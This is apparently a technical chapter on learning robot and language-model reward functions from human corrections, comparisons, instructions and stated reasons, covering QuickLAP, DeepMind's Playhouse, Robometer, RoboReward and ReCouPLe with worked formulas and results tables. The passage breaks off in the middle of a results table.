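### Merging a sentence with a physical correction

In the flight game, the sentence was the system's only evidence about which flight the person wanted. A robot can often learn from what people do as well. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines speech with physical corrections that a person makes while the robot is moving, such as turning a car's steering wheel or pushing a robot arm. The reward is a weighted sum of features the designers chose. For the car, these include distance from traffic cones, lane position and speed.

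A language model, GPT-4o, interprets what the person said in two steps. It first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. Then it proposes a change μ in the weight of each feature and states its confidence m, from 0 to 1. The prompts also list how much the correction changed each feature, written ΔΦ. QuickLAP then updates every weight θ separately:

new θ = old θ + (σ²·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ·σ² + 1)

The number σ² is the assumed variance of the proposed change, and it approaches 0 as the language model's confidence approaches 1. The number Λ is the weight's resistance to change, which is low for relevant features and very high for irrelevant ones. The formula finds the most probable weight given the correction, the words and the old weight. If δ is the change in the weight, the peak of the posterior is where three pulls cancel out:

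ΔΦ + (μ − δ)/σ² − Λ·δ = 0

The first term is the pull from the correction, the second pulls towards the proposed change, and the third pulls back towards the old weight. Solving for δ gives the update directly, so the robot doesn't have to search for it.

Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop and says "Stay away from the laptop." The push raises the distance feature by 0.4, and the language model proposes raising its weight by 1. With Λ = 1, the update depends on the language model's confidence:

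| Confidence | Share of ΔΦ used | Share of μ used | Change in the distance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | +0.41 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | +0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 99% | +0.99 |

If the push also lowered the speed feature by 0.3, learning from the push alone would reduce the weight of speed by 0.3, although the person had no complaint about speed. QuickLAP leaves that weight almost unchanged, because the sentence was only about distance.

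To keep the updates stable, the system limits each proposed change to five times the size of ΔΦ, so if the correction doesn't affect a feature, the words can't change that feature's weight. For example, if someone pushes the arm sideways while saying "Keep the cup upright", the robot learns nothing about tilt unless the push also changed the tilt.

The researchers compared QuickLAP with a method that used only the correction and with a "masked" method, in which the words determined which features the correction could change but did not suggest new weights. In simulated driving, an artificial driver made four corrections, with sentences ranging from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The error is the squared difference between the learned and true weights after scaling, averaged over the features.

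| Scene | Correction only | Masked correction | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's reduction compared with correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |

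The average error over all four roads fell by 59%. Abi Nader and colleagues report a reduction of over 70%, which holds only for the two simplest roads. Across the roads, even the vague instruction "Be careful." reduced the error from 0.514 to 0.277, and "Steer clear of the cone." reduced it to 0.167.

In these simulations, the correction was useful mainly as context for the language model. A version that kept ΔΦ in the prompts but left it out of the update formula did about as well as the full system (0.202 against 0.206 on the busiest road). Removing the physical information from the prompts as well raised the error considerably. The full system therefore uses the correction twice, once through the language model's proposal and once directly in the update formula. This hardly matters when confidence is high, because the direct effect is then tiny, but at moderate confidence the system may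 count the same evidence twice.

The full system had a clearer advantage with real people. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm while speaking. The two versions that used language had similar errors, both lower than with corrections alone. Then 15 non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel. QuickLAP had a lower error than the version without the direct correction (p = 0.015) and than corrections alone (p = 0.040), and participants preferred it to both. They found it more understandable and more collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The study was small, and several p-values were near 0.05. Participants were reproducing driving that the researchers had shown them, so the study didn't test whether the system could learn their own preferences.

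The non-experts' language shows why the correction helped. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any of the features. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and QuickLAP's compromise between the two signals avoided the wrong update. But the formula doesn't record the conflict. In the cup example, contradictory answers left the robot more uncertain, whereas QuickLAP's uncertainty depends only on σ² and Λ, whether or not the words and the correction agree. A robot meant to ask a question after a contradiction would need a separate way to detect it.

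Recording and interpreting each sentence took about three to six seconds. This is fast enough to improve the robot's next attempt, but often too slow to influence the movement the person is correcting.

### Using comparisons instead of corrections

QuickLAP learns from corrections, not comparisons, but the same approach could work when a person watches two videos, picks one and comments on it. ΔΦ would then be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected video. The pull of the choice would no longer be ΔΦ, but:

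(1 − P(choice)) × ΔΦ

P(choice) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's choice under the new weights. It depends on all the weights together, so the robot can no longer update each one separately with a simple formula. Instead, it has to search for the new weights numerically, which is easy because the function it maximizes has only one peak.

With comparisons, the robot would also learn less from repetition. For a single feature with a weight of 0, a ΔΦ of 2, Λ = 1 and no words, a correction raises the weight by 2, and an identical correction raises it by 2 again. A comparison raises it by 0.52 and an identical one by a further 0.32, because the robot gives the second answer a higher probability after learning from the first. This reduces the damage from overcounting but does not remove it. Abi Nader and colleagues tested only corrections, so their results don't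 show how much a comparison version would gain from language.

Demonstrations can inform the prior in the same calculation. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses them to narrow down the likely weights, then refines the estimate with comparisons, giving each kind of feedback its own noise level.

### What the designers must get right

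All of these methods need a suitable list of features or candidate rewards. Suppose the person chose the slow cup video because the cup was very full. None of the three candidates rewards a steady hand, so the method attributes the choice to "safety". The robot will then keep away from laptops, but rush and spill the coffee when no laptop is nearby. More answers of the same kind won't reveal the missing feature. A language model can help select relevant features from a longer list, and neural reward models that take the instruction as input can learn features from data.

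The methods also need a model of how people speak. In the mushroom game, a wrong assumption about how far ahead the speaker was thinking reduced the reward the learner earned. The 0.6 in the cup example could be wrong too, because some people say "Be careful" out of habit and may be almost as likely to say it under "speed" as under "safety". QuickLAP assumes that the language model's proposed changes are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful. If the language model confidently misinterprets a sentence, the formula gives little weight to a correction that might have fixed the mistake.

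Finally, someone has to set the noise level, which can decide the outcome when words and choices conflict. If the person asks for care but picks the quick path, "safety" has a posterior of 0.23 when β is 1 for the choice. The posterior rises to 0.52 with β = 0.25, which treats choices as unreliable, and falls below 0.01 with β = 3. A team can estimate β from comparisons where it already knows which option the person should prefer, but one value may not suit every person or every question. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

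## Training a reward model that reads the instruction and learns from human judgments

With enough examples, a neural network can learn the relevant features, so nobody has to list them in advance. In the most common design, the reward model takes an instruction and a recording of an attempt and outputs a score. The model learns from people's judgments of recorded attempts.

The Bayesian methods treated an instruction such as "Be careful near the laptop" as evidence about a hidden reward. The reward model here instead takes the instruction as an input and scores how well an attempt does what the person asked. A video of a cup landing beside the laptop should score high under "Put the cup beside the laptop" and low under "Put the cup in the sink". All instructions share one network, so what it learns about cups from one instruction can help with another. The 2017 comparison system did not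 take instructions as input, so each new goal needed new comparisons.

### DeepMind's Playhouse study

The first large demonstration came from DeepMind in November 2022. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. Setters either made up their own requests or followed a loose cue such as "Ask the other player to hand you something". The training had five steps:

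1. Pairs of people played together, and the agent learned to copy the solver's movements and words (behavioural cloning).
2. People then played as setters with the cloned agent as solver, in episodes of five minutes.
3. Raters watched recordings of the episodes and marked the moments when the solver made progress or regressed.
4. A reward model learned from these marks.
5. The agent practised in the Playhouse to increase the reward model's score, while continuing to copy the human recordings.

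Under the guidelines, raters were to mark a moment as positive when the solver completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and as negative when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the instruction to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom both counted as progress, while wandering into another room or knocking over other objects counted as a regression. The instruction doesn't mention knocking things over, so human marks can convey preferences that the instruction leaves out.

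Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. That is over 900 times the 5,500 answers the 2017 system used for each Atari game. Most episodes had only one rater, so no one else could catch that rater's mistakes.

### Comparing moments within one episode

Raters would have found it hard to choose the better of two Playhouse episodes, because episodes usually have different rooms, conversations and tasks. They might have had to judge whether one agent stacked towers better than another answered questions about colours. Starting both episodes from the same situation would help, but long interactions soon diverge. On a real robot, someone would also have to put every object back before the second attempt.

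Abramson and colleagues therefore treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the one before it. The reward model outputs a utility U for everything seen and said up to a given moment, including the setter's instruction. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of moments:

positive mark between them: loss = −log σ(U(later) − U(earlier))

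negative mark between them: loss = −log σ(U(earlier) − U(later))

This is the form in the paper's pseudocode. The formula in the main text is easy to misread because it omits the minus sign and puts the earlier utility first.

If a rater marks picking up the duck as progress, training raises the utility after the pickup relative to the utility before it. If the rater marks the pickup as a mistake, perhaps because the setter had asked for a different duck, training lowers the later utility relative to the earlier one.

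If all the marks between two moments have the same sign, the pair counts as a comparison. If the signs differ, training ignores the pair. If there are no marks, the loss is proportional to the squared difference between the two utilities, which discourages the model from changing the utility when nothing notable happened. For example, when a solver picks up the duck and then drops it, the model learns that holding the duck is better than not holding it, either before the pickup or after the drop, but it gets no direct comparison between before and after.

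The researchers also trained a model to predict the marks directly, estimating at each step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none. Agents trained with this model beat the cloned agent but were significantly worse than agents trained on comparisons between moments. One possible reason is that raters don't click at exactly the right instant. A half-second delay changes the correct answer for individual steps, but most pairs of moments stay on the same sides of the mark.

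### Swapped instructions

If most pickups in these recordings have positive marks, a reward model trained only on the recordings could learn to reward every pickup, whatever the setter asked for. To discourage this, the researchers created artificial mistakes for about a third of the episodes. In some, they replaced the instruction with one from another episode, so that a solver who correctly fetched a duck appeared to be answering a request to count the chairs. In others, they replaced what the solver had said.

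Swapping instructions requires no human input. It assumes that a random instruction won't fit the recorded behaviour, which the researchers report was almost always true. But random swaps are usually easy to detect, since telling a duck from a chair is much simpler than telling "beside the laptop" from "behind the laptop". The study also has no version without swapped instructions, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

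### From utility to behaviour

During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

reward = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. If picking up the duck raises the utility by 1 and dropping it lowers the utility by 1, doing both repeatedly earns nothing overall. AGILE, by contrast, rewarded its agent for every step spent in a goal state. Rewarding the change in utility also suits the way the reward model learned. Each of its comparisons stays within a single episode, so adding 10 to every utility in an episode would change neither the loss nor the rewards.

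The agent needed far more practice than people could supervise live, so the system replayed old episodes. It set up the same rooms, repeated the human setter's recorded words and movements, and let the agent act freely. However, the recorded setter couldn't respond to the agent, so a question such as "The white or the red one?" would go unanswered.

### What the Playhouse agents learned

In live tests, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent, and finished faster. Its success rate was 93% of the rate for human solvers (the paper also gives 92%), which implies a human rate of about 96%.

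In one automatic test, the agents had to put one object next to another. The cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. The agent trained with reinforcement learning also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters on all six automatic tests.

The best evidence for using human judgments comes from agents trained on hand-written rewards for those six tests. These agents did well on the tests but poorly on 162 harder requests from real users, where people judged the results. On those requests, the agents trained on human marks did significantly better than the cloned agents. A hand-written reward for "next to" can teach an agent to pass a test about position without preparing it for the many other things people ask.

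The researchers also repeated the process for one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, trained a new agent, collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again. Each round improved the results, and the second agent scored better than people. Repetition matters because raters only judge behaviour that the current agent produces, and an improved agent does things that the reward model was not trained to score.

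Agents improved less at answering questions than at moving and handling objects. Abramson and colleagues also worry that their method could produce short-sighted agents. Raters find it easier to judge what just happened than its later consequences, and every mark counts equally. An agent may have to move a chair away from its final position to reach something behind it. If raters often mark this as a regression, the agent may avoid the only route to the goal. The discount factor of 0.96 could make this worse, since a reward 50 steps away counts for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

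The study shows that comparing moments works at a large scale. It doesn't show that this works better than comparing whole episodes, because it included no reward model trained on whole-episode comparisons.

### Robometer

Few robotics teams can collect five million human judgments, but they have plenty of recordings. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such recordings to train one reward model for many robots. The model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained network that processes images and text. Given an instruction and one video, it estimates how much of the task the robot has completed at each frame and whether it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also estimates which one better fulfils the instruction.

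For successful demonstrations, the progress target is proportional to the time elapsed, so it is 0.5 halfway through the video and 1 at the end. Many operators keep recording after the task is done, so the team watched ten videos from each source and set a typical finishing point.

Failed attempts don't have such obvious targets. If a robot carries a cup halfway, drops it and picks it up again, it's unclear what its progress should be at each moment, but it clearly did worse than a robot that delivered the cup. Comparisons can therefore make use of failures that progress targets cannot. Robometer trains on both by adding the losses:

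loss = comparison loss + progress loss + success loss

The comparisons come from three sources. The first pairs two attempts at the same instruction, such as a success and a failure. The second pairs videos of two different tasks and compares them under one of the two instructions. The matching video should rank higher, and the other gets a progress target of zero throughout. This has the same purpose as swapping instructions in the Playhouse. The third takes a successful video and plays part of it backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

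Robometer's network processes both videos together, so it can look for differences between them, whereas the Bradley–Terry model scores each video separately and then compares the scores. This change considerably improved Robometer's ability to rank attempts. But when a policy is being trained, each attempt has no second video to compare it with, so the reward comes from the progress estimate. The comparisons affect this reward only indirectly, because the two outputs share most of the network.

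#### How well it ranks attempts

The training set contains just over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. For testing, the researchers collected new recordings at three institutions, with failed, mediocre and successful attempts at each task. The paper gives the size of this test set as 976 recordings in one place and 571 in another. They measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. They also measured how steadily the score rises during successful videos by correlating it with time.

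| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only, successful attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, still no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Comparisons improved the ranking substantially, even before the researchers added any failures. The correlation with time hardly changed, except on one two-armed robot where the progress-only model did badly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, explain that this correlation is a weak test because any score that rises with time will pass, including one that would keep rising after the robot drops the cup.

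Each source of comparisons helped. Without the pairs of different tasks, τ fell from 0.64 to 0.56, which is direct evidence that mismatched instructions are useful training data. Without the reversed videos, τ fell to 0.48.

The wording of the instruction also affected the reward. In one example of a robot making coffee, the model's progress estimates stalled and sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when it listed the steps. A team using such a model may need to describe a long task more fully than it would for a person.

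#### Training robots with it

The researchers then used Robometer to improve π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm. π0 turns random noise into movements, and a small additional policy learned to choose the noise while π0 stayed fixed. Robometer also detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

π0 initially succeeded in 20% of attempts to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer, it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward, an earlier reward model, it reached 55%. On a two-stage task, which involved putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. The paper attributes the difference partly to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

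Each figure comes from 20 trials. The first difference is 17 successes against 11, and if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time. The second difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

### RoboReward

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) designed to judge complete attempts. They trained it to output a single score for how an attempt ended, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The robot experiments with Robometer used these scores as rewards during the attempt as well as at the end.

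Another difference is that RoboReward trains on scores instead of comparisons. Some scores come from RoboArena, where people choose tasks for robots and grade how much of each task the robot completed. Most of the other recordings are successful demonstrations, which get a 5. To create examples with lower scores, the researchers cut some videos short and gave others a new instruction.

These new instructions are more demanding than random swaps. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model writes one instruction that the video only partly fulfils, such as putting the pepper on a shelf, and another that the video doesn't fulfil at all, such as cleaning the pot. Another check discards examples whose scores don't seem to fit. Training the smaller model without any of these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the full test, but hardly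 changed its error on RoboArena's recordings, which already include natural failures.

Lee and colleagues also compared RoboReward with a person who gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure during training. They ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
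| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward accounted for most of the improvement, but the robot still learned better from a person. RoboReward was also more accurate than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, when the researchers tested the scores alone. In simulation, they again found that more accurate reward models produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83). Metz and colleagues had found a weaker relationship, possibly because they compared different kinds of feedback in very different environments, while Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model on three similar tasks.

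Roughly a third of Robometer's improvement in ranking over RoboReward comes from its training method, and the rest comes from its larger dataset. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, it reached a τ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. Training on the larger dataset raised Robometer's τ to 0.64.

### Which judgments came from people

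Papers on reward models often call any pair with a known winner a "preference," even if no person chose the winner. This matters when a team wants to know whose preferences its agent has learned.

| Training data | What determined the better one |
|---|---|
| Playhouse marks | A person watched the episode and marked progress or regression |
| Playhouse swapped instructions | The computer assumed that a random instruction didn't fit |
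| Robometer, RoboArena attempts | The computer compared progress scores that people had given |
| Robometer, other successes and failures | Existing labels, many of them from simulators or automatic checks |
| Robometer, different tasks | The computer assumed that each video matched its own instruction |
| Robometer, reversed videos | The computer assumed that playing a success backwards undid progress |

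The Robometer team collected no new human comparisons, and only about 1% of its recordings came from RoboArena. People contributed a great deal by performing the demonstrations, but a demonstration shows one acceptable way to do a task, not which of two acceptable ways a person prefers.

This limits what Robometer could learn about the two cup videos. Both count as successes, so neither is automatically preferred. Robometer also reduces each video to eight evenly spaced frames, so a slow trajectory looks much like a quick one. A Playhouse rater could have marked the close pass as a mistake, as raters did when the solver knocked over other objects. Robometer can also accept human comparisons and adapts well to new data, so a team could train it further on people's choices between such videos. The team would probably also have to give it information about speed.

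A language model can also provide the comparisons. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5 mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also pick the better video in each of a set of pairs. In about 20% of pairs, the video with the higher score lost the direct comparison. The comparisons agreed better with human judgments than the scores did, so the researchers changed the scores to fit the comparisons.

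Their method orders the videos from worst to best according to the comparisons, then averages neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. In their example, four videos in this order have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are reversed, so both become 2.5, which rounds up to 3. This removes the reversal but gives the two videos equal scores, even though one beat the other. The method also can't correct a comparison that GPT-5 mini got wrong.

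In an independent test, Liang, Lin and colleagues evaluated 27 of these reward models, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked complete attempts well enough to select good ones. Scores during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked how far the attempt had gone more closely than whether the task was in a better state. RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but worst at detecting when a robot had undone its progress. None of the models signalled when the camera had missed the decisive moment. A robot that learns from such a reward at every step could therefore learn to keep moving without getting closer to completing the task.

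### The same structure in language models

Language models are usually trained in much the same way. The prompt is the instruction, the answer is the trajectory, and people compare answers to the same prompt. This avoids the problem that led DeepMind to compare moments, because a language model can easily produce two answers from exactly the same starting text, as Abramson and colleagues point out.

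OpenAI's InstructGPT made this approach widely known. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to copy answers written by people, which is behavioural cloning for text. People then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons and takes much less work than asking about each pair separately. The researchers used these comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer as input.

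Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to earn a higher reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it had copied. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable, just as Playhouse utilities aren't comparable between episodes. If a poem scores 4 and a recipe scores 2, the poem isn't necessarily better. This is harmless when the policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt.

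Developers still use human comparisons, but these no longer supply the whole reward. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward in the last stage of training. Fixed rules check things like format, another language model compares answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data scores answers that have no reference. Human preferences therefore matter most in Qwen3's training when neither a rule nor a reference answer can settle which reply is better. Some developers also generate comparisons from written principles, or skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons (direct preference optimisation).

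## Adding stated reasons to comparisons

Even a reward model that takes the instruction as input can learn the wrong feature from people's choices. Suppose a robot has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison is between lifting a large red box and lifting a small blue one, and people always prefer the large one. Size and redness explain these choices equally well, as speed and distance did for the cup videos. If the robot later finds a large blue box next to a small red one, a reward model that learned to favor red will lead it to pick the small box.

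*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses this example to argue for asking people to explain their choices. Typing "because the box is larger" takes under ten seconds, and it rules out colour as the basis for the choice if the reason is true and the training method can use it.

### Accurate on the test set, wrong in use

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of spurious cues in rewards learned from comparisons. It used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared trajectories using the true reward, and the researchers trained each reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true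 reward.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the poor policies higher scores than the good ones, so more reinforcement learning would not have helped. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a smaller distance between them. These are equivalent while the spoon is in front of the face. Past the mouth, the difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

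The held-out comparisons didn't reveal this, because they came from the same kind of recordings as the training data. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest reward, which takes the policy into situations that the recordings don't cover. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs left in. This isn't an option for a robot with a camera, because every image shows colours and backgrounds along with the things that matter.

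*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. A policy can also pick up a spurious cue even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents could learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Stated reasons would not prevent this, because they correct the reward, which was already right.

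### Using a reason to highlight moments

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add a written explanation after each choice. GPT-4 receives the text and a short list of features that the designers chose. For a robot moving among people, these were distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. For each feature the text mentions, GPT-4 outputs whether the robot did well on it and whether the feature's value was high or low. For example, it converted "Did not hit a human" to distance to people, positive, high.

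A program then searches the preferred video for the short stretch where that feature is highest or lowest, and marks it as a positive or negative highlight. Training adds two terms to the usual comparison loss:

loss = comparison loss − α₊ × (reward on positive highlights) + α₋ × (reward on negative highlights)

The numbers α₊ and α₋ set how much the highlights count. Minimising this loss raises the reward where the person approved and lowers it where they objected. (The formulas printed in the paper have the opposite signs on the two highlight terms, which contradicts the aim that the paper states.)

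In simulation, agents trained with 200 explained choices learned faster than agents trained with 400 plain ones, on both a running robot and a reaching arm. Most of the benefit came from combining the choices with the highlights that explained them. The runner reached a final reward of 2,378 with both. With highlights alone, it reached only 635, or 968 when given twice as many. However, a program generated the highlights, using the runner's forward speed and the arm's distance from its target. These quantities make up most of the true reward in these tasks, so the highlights revealed more about the reward than a person's would.

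The researchers also recruited 40 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of videos of a robot that had to reach a star without upsetting three people in its way. Half of the participants could also explain their choices. The policy trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained without them. The researchers trained only one reward model on each group's 400 answers, and the paper doesn't report how much the result would vary with other participants.

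People wrote an explanation for 61% of the choices in which they had a preference. GPT-4 matched a human labeller on the feature 86% of the time, on the sentiment 77% of the time and on the magnitude 80% of the time. About 12% of the features it reported were not in the explanations. It misread speed most often, perhaps because a fast robot reaches the star sooner but makes people less comfortable.

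Highlights show the reward model when something good happened, but not which feature of that moment was good. In the box example, the large box is also the red one, so raising the reward at the moment the robot lifts it leaves size and colour as closely linked as before.

### Using a reason to create new comparisons

To separate size from colour, the reward model needs a comparison in which the two features favour different items. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) creates such comparisons from people's descriptions of their choices. A person compares two mushrooms overall and on each feature, such as colour or smell, then describes which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature the person doesn't mention did not affect this choice, so it creates a new comparison by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the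 same winner.

If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one "because it's larger", the method swaps the colours and adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. A reward model that favours red boxes gets that comparison wrong, so training moves it away from redness. With the two cup videos, the reason "because it stays clear of the laptop" would add a comparison in which a quick, wide trajectory beats a slow, close one, and a reward model that simply penalises speed would get it wrong. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap the other five, including swapping none, so one answer can produce 31 extra comparisons.

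Each of these generated comparisons is false if the person cared about a feature they didn't mention. For example, exchanging how upright the cup was could create a comparison that favors spilling the coffee. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by using only values from the pair the person saw, and they don't conclude that an unmentioned feature never matters.

In simulations with perfect answers, the method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone, and it helped most when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on 20 reward functions from the flight-booking game by Lin and colleagues, where GPT-4 inferred from players' real messages which features they cared about. In both tests, the reward was a simple weighted sum of listed features. Exchanging colours is easy when they are listed as features but much harder in a video, and it's not clear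 what exchanging the politeness of two paragraphs would mean.

A further test with 36 participants, 12 for each type of question, had similar results. People who compared every feature took longer and found the task more challenging than people who only compared mushrooms, but people who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer. Since this last group had strictly more to do, the discrepancy is probably due more to the small group sizes than to the questions. All the participants worked from reward functions that the researchers had given them, so the study tested whether people can report a rule they have just been taught, not whether they know their own reasons.

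### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, works without a list of features. A pretrained language model, T5, turns the instruction into a list of numbers called an embedding, θ, and turns the stated reason into another, ψ. T5 stays fixed. A separate network learns to turn each trajectory into an embedding φ of the same length. The reward is the dot product of the trajectory and the instruction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

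reward = φ · θ

ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's embedding in two. One part lies along the direction of the reason and the other part is what remains:

aligned part: φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ

remainder: φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Taking the dot product of each part with θ gives an aligned reward and a remainder reward, which add up to the full reward. Suppose a person prefers trajectory A, with embedding (3, 1), to trajectory B, with embedding (1, 4). The reason is (1, 0) and the instruction is (1, 1). The reason points along the first coordinate, so A splits into (3, 0) and (0, 1), and B into (1, 0) and (0, 4).

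| | A | B | Difference | Predicted chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Aligned reward | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Remainder reward | 1 | 4 | −3 | |

The full reward gets this choice wrong, while the aligned reward gets it right. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the aligned reward alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice:

reason loss = −log σ(aligned reward of A − aligned reward of B)

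That comes to 0.13 here. With this loss alone, the full reward could still rank B first. The finished reward model has to use the full reward because the new trajectories it scores come without stated reasons. ReCouPLe therefore needs a second loss to control the remainder, and the paper gives two versions.

The equality version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises any difference between the two remainder rewards:

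equality penalty = (remainder reward of A − remainder reward of B)²

In the example, the penalty is (1 − 4)² = 9. If training changed the embeddings to (3, 2.5) and (1, 2.5), the penalty would fall to zero and the full rewards would be 5.5 and 3.5. The full reward would also predict the choice of A with probability 0.88.

The inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC, allows the remainders to differ but favours a larger gap in the aligned reward:

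inequality loss = −log σ(aligned difference − remainder difference) + comparison loss on the full reward

The differences here are 2 and −3, so the first term is −log σ(5), or about 0.01. That is close to its minimum of zero even though the remainder favours the wrong trajectory, so the correction has to come from the ordinary comparison loss, which is 1.31. This version suits data in which people give many different reasons and trajectories differ in several ways that matter, while the equality version suits data in which the same few reasons keep coming up.

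Both versions also add a penalty when the aligned reward exceeds a set share of the total, to stop the model from attributing the whole reward to the reason. The final loss is a weighted sum of the reason loss, this penalty, and either the equality penalty or the inequality loss.

The reason can affect the reward only if its embedding overlaps with the instruction's. If the two embeddings were at right angles, every trajectory would have an aligned reward of zero. In the main experiment the embeddings overlap by design, because the instruction mentions "the larger cube" and the reason is that "the cube is larger".

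### What happened when the colours changed

In each task of the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. During training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Place and Push. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the preferred trajectory higher. Size is the causal feature and colour the distractor, although the paper accidentally reverses them in one sentence.

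They compared ReCouPLe with ordinary comparison models trained on one task or several, and with Reason-Feature Preference, their adaptation of the method by Peng and colleagues. The adaptation adds a loss for how well each trajectory matches the reason, but it omits the part of the original most relevant to spurious cues, which creates new comparisons by exchanging features. All figures are averages of three training runs.

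| Training method | Pick (two tasks) | Place (two tasks) | Pick (four tasks) | Pull (four tasks) | Pick from images (two tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task only | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Comparisons, all tasks | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
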